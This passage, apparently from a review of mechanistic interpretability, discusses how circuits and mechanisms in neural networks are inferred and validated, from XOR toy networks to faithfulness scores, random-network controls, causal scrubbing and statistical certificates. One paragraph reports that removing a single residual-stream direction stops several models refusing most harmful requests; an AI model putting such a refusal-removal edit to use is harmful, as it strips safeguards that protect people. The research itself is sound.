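The first neuron in layer 2 is on when OR − AND + copy − 1.5 is above zero, and the second is on when OR − AND − copy − 0.5 is above zero. The output is on if either neuron is on. Swapping the value of OR or AND between inputs always gives the output that the not-both algorithm predicts. Swapping the values of the layer 2 neurons between inputs always gives the output that the one-alone algorithm predicts, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100% for both algorithms.

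The two algorithms describe different layers of the network, and both are correct but partial accounts. The network computes OR and AND, then uses the copy of a to work out which input is on alone. A researcher who tested only one algorithm would report success and might conclude that the other was false. When two algorithms both pass, it is worth checking whether they apply to the same neurons before treating them as competing explanations.

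### Different circuits for the same copying task

Larger networks raise a similar question about circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again. It then had to predict the target by copying it from earlier in the sequence.

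The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control group. For each of these five conditions, they made three separate samples and used ACDC to find a circuit from each, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had on average only 37% of their combined edges in common, but two circuits from the same band had only 39% in common. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms. The circuits also differed in size, with those for rare words consistently bigger than those for common words in the four larger models.

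To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions as a core and added the edges found only in one band. They then compared how much accuracy this added on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own band

The extra edges don't seem specific to rare words, because most of their benefit carried over to words in other frequency bands. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The same number of random edges added one point. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy.

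The researchers explain this by redundancy. When several routes through a model do the same job, small differences between samples affect which ones ACDC keeps. On this view, the circuits are samples from a set of interchangeable alternatives. The 75 circuits would then conflict much less than they appear to, and the same may be true of many of the 85 circuits for XOR.

But the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was again high, but the pattern mostly reversed.

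Transfer measures only whether circuits give the right outputs. A not-both circuit and a one-alone circuit would also transfer perfectly, since both compute XOR. The researchers partly addressed this with interchange interventions, replacing the activations at the last position with those from a sequence in another frequency band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the other sequence at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best late in the network, in layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the model may already have computed the answer, so the result is better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share the steps leading to it.

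We can learn more about the steps from the parts that the circuits share. Previous token heads and induction heads work together to do this sort of copying, and the core shared by all five conditions contained 85% to 100% of their mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of them used different parts for these two rules. In those six, edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other, and transfer efficiency was about −6%. The test is useful but fairly easy, because the two rules require different answers. It doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that always give the same answer, as with XOR.

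The evidence also doesn't settle where the redundancy comes from. The search may be unstable, many small circuits may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent pathways. The researchers find direct support for the first two and say that confirming the third would require targeted ablations of several of the circuits.

### How hard is it to find the best circuit?

Researchers can reduce the number of candidates by accepting only the smallest circuit that works, but finding it may be impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, too many to test. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether any method could avoid such an exhaustive search.

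Researchers have proved that, for many versions of the circuit-finding problem, no method whose running time stays manageable as the network grows can always succeed, under standard assumptions in computer science. The local version asks for a circuit that gives the right output on one particular input, and finding the smallest such circuit is already intractable. The global version asks for a circuit that works on every input. A proposed global circuit is also hard to check, because checking it may require trying every input, and a network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ of them.

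Adolfi and colleagues show that many of these problems remain hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are kept small, and that several kinds of approximate answer are also intractable to compute.

They did identify some easier problems, such as finding what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but stops working if one known part is removed. Suppose the full network gives the right answer and the network with everything ablated doesn't. If we ablate the neurons one after another in a fixed order, the answer must go wrong at some point. To find such a point, we can test the halfway stage, then the middle of whichever half goes from right to wrong, and so on. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. This gives us a working circuit and a neuron it needs, but the circuit may be very large, and a different order may give a different one.

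These results concern the worst case, so they mean that any efficient method will fail on some networks. Proofs of this type usually rely on networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Training may rarely produce such networks, so methods such as ACDC may often find good circuits in practice. The proofs are also about multilayer perceptrons, not trained language models. Still, a researcher who has found a small circuit can't assume it is the smallest without a reason to think the network is an easy case.

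Methods that remove one part at a time can stop at a circuit that still contains unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that this happens for infinitely many networks. It can happen with just two neurons, if one adds 1 to the output and the other subtracts 1. Removing either one changes the output, so the method keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged.

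### Choosing among explanations

Even if researchers could find the simplest explanation, it might not be the right one. Written with AND, OR and NOT, the not-both algorithm takes four operations and the one-alone algorithm takes five. The difference gives us no reason to believe that the one-alone network uses the not-both algorithm, and the network's activations show that it doesn't. The ranking also depends on the choice of operations. If "x AND NOT y" counts as one operation, each algorithm takes three. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well, but it doesn't help when two circuits are equally small, as when a network contains two identical copies of a mechanism.

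A stricter rule would require circuits to be complete as well as faithful, so they couldn't leave out a spare copy. This would probably eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits. If an explanation had to cover the whole network, only one circuit would remain, though it could still have hundreds of logical readings. Stricter rules also make explanations longer, as Braun and colleagues found with their circuit for "The princess lost".

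Researchers could instead accept that there are many valid circuits and report what they have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes a lot of noise, but it can hide redundancy. In the network with two copies, each run might find one copy at random. In three runs, one copy must appear at least twice, so the majority rule would keep it and discard the other. Reporting the full set of circuits, and how often each part appeared, would avoid this.

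This approach also depends on when two explanations count as equivalent. The two XOR algorithms are equivalent if they only have to predict the same outputs for inputs of zeros and ones, and the report would then have to leave the mechanism open. Requiring them to predict the effects of interventions as well makes it possible to tell them apart in the simple networks. A claim that two circuits are interchangeable is therefore incomplete without the tests that both passed.

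Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique. They suggest that an explanation may be good enough for some purposes if it lets people predict and control the network. If uniqueness matters, for example because people want to understand the network, they suggest stricter criteria. They also point to a 2024 framework by Vilas and colleagues that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation.

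Even if we want only prediction and control from an explanation, control can be a demanding test of it. Suppose someone wants an XOR network to output 1 when both inputs are on. According to the not-both algorithm, they should turn the AND neuron off. According to the one-alone algorithm, they should turn one of the hidden neurons on. Following the wrong algorithm would change nothing, because both hidden neurons are already on in the not-both network and already off in the one-alone network. In the network with two hidden layers, either change works, so someone who only wanted to change the output would not need to choose between the algorithms.

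## How is an inferred mechanism validated?

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers can't check an inferred one against it. They can instead test their methods on systems that people designed and already understand. If a method gives a wrong explanation of one of those systems, there is little reason to trust its results on a language model.

### The microprocessor test

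Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and other early computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from transistors and logic gates to adders and registers. The researchers simulated it as it started three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded all 3,510 transistors.

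They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The system broke when any one of 55% of the transistors was removed, so a failure after removing a part is weak evidence of what that part does.

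Observing the chip was no more informative. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the researchers knew that the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some matched real signals in the chip, including its clock. Like a successful probe, this showed that the activity contained the information but revealed little about how the chip processes it. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

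Jonas and Kording partly blame their choice of behaviours. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose narrower tasks, so the study is less damaging to their methods than to those of neuroscience. But a task that looks simple to a person may use more than one mechanism in the network.

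### Networks with planted algorithms

Researchers can also test an inference method on a neural network built to run a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then compare the mechanism they infer from the transformer with the original program. Nobody is likely to write such a program for everything a language model does, so compiled transformers will remain much simpler than the models researchers most want to understand.

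Compiled weights don't come from training either. *InterpBench* (2024) partly addresses this with 85 "semi-synthetic" transformers, each trained so that swapping activations between inputs has the same effects as in a compiled transformer. The algorithm and its location are therefore known, although training produced the weights. One more model follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing a sentence with a name.

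The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), compares methods on common tasks. Its results support attribution methods, such as edge attribution patching, but cast doubt on using sparse autoencoders to locate known causal variables. Autoencoders might still help to find unknown ones.

Success on planted circuits may not carry over to learned ones, which are less tidy and so harder to find. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned three requirements into statistical tests: a circuit should preserve the network's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. Of six circuits taken from earlier papers, the planted ones came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the requirements to varying degrees. In two cases, removing a fifth of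 the edges made little difference.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between circuits by comparing their faithfulness scores, so they also need to test the score itself. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether faithfulness can be higher for the worse of two circuits of the same size.

They measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's on 100 validation prompts. They measured held-out behaviour on another 100 prompts, for most tasks as the percentage of cases in which the circuit gave the same answer as the full network. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on held-out behaviour.

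Four automated methods produced the circuits on 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four using pretrained language models with published circuits. Each method ran 30 times per task, with a different random seed and 100 discovery prompts each time, for 1,680 runs in total. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks. The number in brackets is the average loss in held-out behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the worse circuit because it scored better on faithfulness.

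| Discovery method | Ablation with values from other inputs | Ablation with averages | Ablation with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP, which learns what to keep by optimisation | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

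A score unrelated to quality would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness is better than guessing, though not always by much. Most of the losses are small. One percentage point is one prompt in 100, so many of these pairs may be near-ties that a different set of prompts would reverse.

The losses are harder to dismiss in a second experiment, in which the researchers made rival circuits by replacing some parts of a published or planted circuit with others. On a task that involved completing a range of years with a plausible end date, faithfulness with zero ablation misranked 53% of the pairs, and the circuits it wrongly scored higher were on average 26 points worse. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness misranked 72% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one, and the circuits it scored higher were on average 61 points worse.

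Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to ablation. A circuit normally receives signals from the rest of the network, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit can then score well on faithfulness because it works well with the replacements, even if it reproduces the network's behaviour poorly. To test this, they restored some of the original outside signals in 100 misranked pairs, without changing either circuit. The better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness in 96 of the pairs.

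They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so luck could have produced some of these reversals, but they counted only those that also held on new prompts. Restoring most of the signals makes a circuit behave much more like the full network, which could by itself remove misrankings. The best evidence is therefore the 60 pairs in which restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

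The study's own standard is questionable. The researchers also ablated everything outside the circuit when they measured held-out behaviour, so their standard is a second kind of faithfulness, and a circuit with the wrong mechanism could score well on it. But when two reasonable scores disagree this often, neither is a safe basis for choosing a circuit. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the full network's answer on only 34% of new prompts, and several automated methods found circuits that did slightly better.

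Misranking was also about twice as common in the pretrained models as in InterpBench (18.0% versus 8.7% when the replacements came from other inputs). This is another reason to think planted circuits make methods look more reliable than they are.

### Random networks and random circuits

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests will produce about 50.

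*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a version of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this to some extent. A random network has learned nothing about reviews, but its activations still preserve information about the words.

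Researchers can guard against this by applying the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights. The probability of getting such a good score by chance is then at most about

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the control is practical even for large models. To test narrower alternatives, a researcher can randomise only one block of the network, shuffle a probe's labels, or use a copy from early in training.

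*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with random networks a low bar. The comparison can expose a method that finds structure everywhere, but it can't help choose between incompatible explanations that fit the trained network equally well, as in the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they would consider, and how they measure error. It also asks them to report all the explanations that do equally well.

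For circuits, the usual control is a random circuit of the same size. Khadka (2026, *MechRL*) trained an AI agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges. One circuit it found is for picking the right pronoun for a named person. This circuit has 628 edges and scored 0.997 for faithfulness, while random sets of the same size scored zero. Khadka also checked that the circuit contained all seven components that earlier researchers had identified, and that removing it destroyed the behaviour.

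A random circuit is easy to outperform. In this study GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so a 628-edge circuit contains about 2% of them. A random 2% has only about an eight-in-a-million chance of containing any particular three-edge path, so almost every random circuit is broken. The altered circuits that Geng and colleagues made are much harder to outperform, because many of them keep most of a working circuit. Comparison with earlier research is also useful, but only where that research was right.

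### Causal scrubbing

A more demanding control randomises everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses a hypothesis about a network to identify which activations could be replaced with values from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour, if the hypothesis is right. It then makes all these replacements and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

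Suppose a researcher thinks that the first hidden neuron of the not-both network detects whether exactly one input is on, and that the second neuron does nothing. If so, it should be safe to replace the first neuron's value with its value on any input that has the same XOR, and the second neuron's value with its value on any input at all. In reality, the first neuron computes OR and the second computes AND. If the four inputs are equally common and the researcher draws the replacements separately, the network makes these errors:

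| Input | Correct output | Chance of an error after the replacements |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3/8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 3/8 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to about 69%, so the hypothesis is wrong. Under the correct hypothesis, the first neuron's value may be replaced only with its value on an input with the same OR, and the second's only with its value on an input with the same AND. These replacements change nothing, so accuracy stays at 100%.

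Redwood Research used the method to refine its understanding of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether brackets balance. However, a hypothesis in which every activation depends on every detail of the input always passes the test, because it permits no replacements. Researchers therefore have to consider how much a hypothesis allows them to randomise as well as whether the behaviour survives.

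### The price of a claim about mechanism

All these experiments use a limited number of inputs and interventions, so their results might be due to chance. Neuroscientists and psychologists routinely calculate how much data they need before they start. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how to calculate this for claims about mechanisms.

They define a certificate as a rule that lets researchers declare a claim true, with a probability of at most α of doing so when it is false. Researchers may check the results after every intervention and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. On average, a certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least

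log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. D* measures how easily experiments can distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false:

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each a is a type of experiment, wₐ is the share of effort spent on it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its possible results. KL is the measure of difference between probabilities that Braun and colleagues used. The formula gives the mix of experiments that best rules out the false alternative that is hardest to rule out.

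With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is log(20)/0.01, or about 300 interventions. Roughly this many are needed to show that a swap works more than 90% of the time when its true success rate is 94%. The number rises quickly as the true rate approaches 90%.

| True success rate | D* for the claim "above 90%" | Minimum interventions at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | about 290 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,300 |
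| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work needed for a certificate. Real certificates take more work than the minimum, and in the audits that tested this rule on circuits, they took between 3.5 and 19 times as much.

If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough. He et al. built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one that passes its signal along a chain, that give identical outputs for every input at the time the output is due. An experimenter who only sets inputs and reads outputs at that time can never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The two XOR networks are a simpler example of the same problem.

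Incomplete internal recordings can also leave D* at zero. With one of the four units unrecorded, networks with very different internal organisation could produce exactly the same data.

### Certified circuits

He and colleagues studied circuit size in trained networks, defined as the smallest number of parts that carry the answer. A set of parts counts as carrying the answer if an interchange intervention on it succeeds more than, say, 90% of the time.

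Thirty recurrent networks trained to compute the XOR of all the bits so far were all perfectly accurate, but ten had a circuit size of two hidden units, nineteen had three, and one had four. In the name-completion task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture, differing from each other only in their random seeds, needed two each. At a threshold of 95%, those five no longer all needed the same number of heads.

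These differences are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than the paper's title suggests. If the best pair of heads succeeds 89.9% of the time in one model and 90.1% in another, the models have different circuit sizes but may work in almost the same way. The researchers describe this problem themselves, and one model's circuit size went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. The circuits also include only the two or three heads that carry the answer at the last word, which is a much smaller claim than Wang and colleagues' account of what each of 26 heads does.

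He and his colleagues then tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of attention heads that seemed to carry the answer and ran a pilot study. Before the main experiment, they registered each claim and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, compared with the 80% they had expected.

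The usual practice of testing circuits on a fixed batch of prompts is much less reliable than the certificates. It accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

The amount of testing a claim needs also depends on its form. Researchers can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but to show that no pair is enough, they have to rule out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. They did both for some models and found that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

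The researchers chose their claims after a search and a pilot study had suggested they were true, so the 220 successes don't mean that 99% of published circuits are correct. A certificate covers one kind of intervention on one kind of prompt. It doesn't explain what the heads compute, and another set of heads might do equally well.

Swapping activations also can't distinguish a genuine mechanism from an artificial one. If swaps along a dormant pathway or a parasite feature produced the predicted output often enough, a researcher could certify that too. He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops a model from refusing most harmful requests. In five models, refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. The result is strong and useful, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

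### Certifying a single score

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses similar statistics for the narrower purpose of putting a reliable range around the score of an existing explanation. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance, and it becomes too optimistic if they keep checking and stop when the result looks good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often they check the results.

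In one experiment, researchers changed a prompt to disrupt GPT-2 small's answer, then restored parts of the model's name-completion circuit. A recovery of 1 means the model's normal preference for the correct name has fully returned.

| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Tests needed to certify at least 0.90 | Tests needed to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
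| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

A few hundred tests are often enough to report a score with a range, so researchers have little excuse for leaving the range out. But the three-head circuit passes almost as easily as the 13-head circuit, so we can't tell from a high certified score which one is the better explanation.

The result also depends on which interventions researchers choose. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between images, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Someone who saw only the first figure would be far too confident in the simplification. Asiaee accepts that certifying a score doesn't establish that it measures the right thing.

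### Compact proofs

Researchers can sometimes prove how well a network performs instead of estimating it from a sample of inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. For a network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. A good explanation of the network should make a shorter proof possible. If the network works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a researcher can check from the weights that larger numbers always attract more attention and that each number is copied correctly. This proof is shorter because it checks single numbers and pairs rather than every group of four.

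*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. It calculated a guaranteed minimum for each network's accuracy, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later did for networks that combine permutations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers who use this method judge an explanation by how high the guaranteed minimum is and how little computation is needed to establish it.

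The researchers could write more efficient proofs when they understood more of the network. They could also use the height of the guarantee to grade how faithful an interpretation was. This method has an advantage over faithfulness scores because it covers every input and doesn't require ablating part of the network.

Explanations of trained networks are only approximate, which is the main obstacle to proving guarantees from them. A proof has to allow for all the small errors adding up in the worst possible way. For example, an explanation might ignore 100 small effects, each of which could raise or lower the output by 0.01. If their directions are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 1.0. In a larger network, these allowances could make the guarantee too loose to be useful, even if the explanation is nearly right.

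The transformers in the study had one attention layer and no MLP layers, and the researchers made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about what attention copies. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center is attempting something similar. For large models, a weak guarantee is therefore little evidence against an explanation.

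### Predictions and edits

A more practical test is to use the mechanism to predict something new. Gao and colleagues used their circuit for closing brackets to predict that the model would fail on long lists. The new inputs have to differ from those used to infer the mechanism in a way that matters to the explanation.

It also helps to write the prediction down first, as He and colleagues did with their claims and costs, because someone who sees the result first can usually find a way to make the explanation fit. The prediction should also be likely to fail if the explanation is wrong. In the Dallas experiment, the two-step account predicted that activating the California features would produce "Sacramento". If the intervention had merely made the model name a state capital at random, it would have given that answer about one time in 50. Predicting only that the answer would change would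 have been a much weaker test, because naming a random capital would usually change it too.

Edits to a network's weights allow equally precise predictions. If a researcher removes the AND neuron's connection to the output in the not-both network, only the output for (1, 1) should change. If the network used the one-alone algorithm instead, removing the second hidden neuron's connection to the output would change the output only when b is on alone. Predicting what stays the same is as important as predicting what changes. For example, a researcher who edits a language model's mechanism for refusing requests should also say beforehand which other answers will stay the same.

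Jonas and Kording discuss two further standards: repairing a broken system and replacing one of its parts with an artificial one. An engineer could replace the 6502's adder with another that gives the same results and predict that every game would run as before. Success would confirm what the adder does and how it connects to the rest of the chip, but not how the original adder works, because a replacement that added by a different method would also pass.
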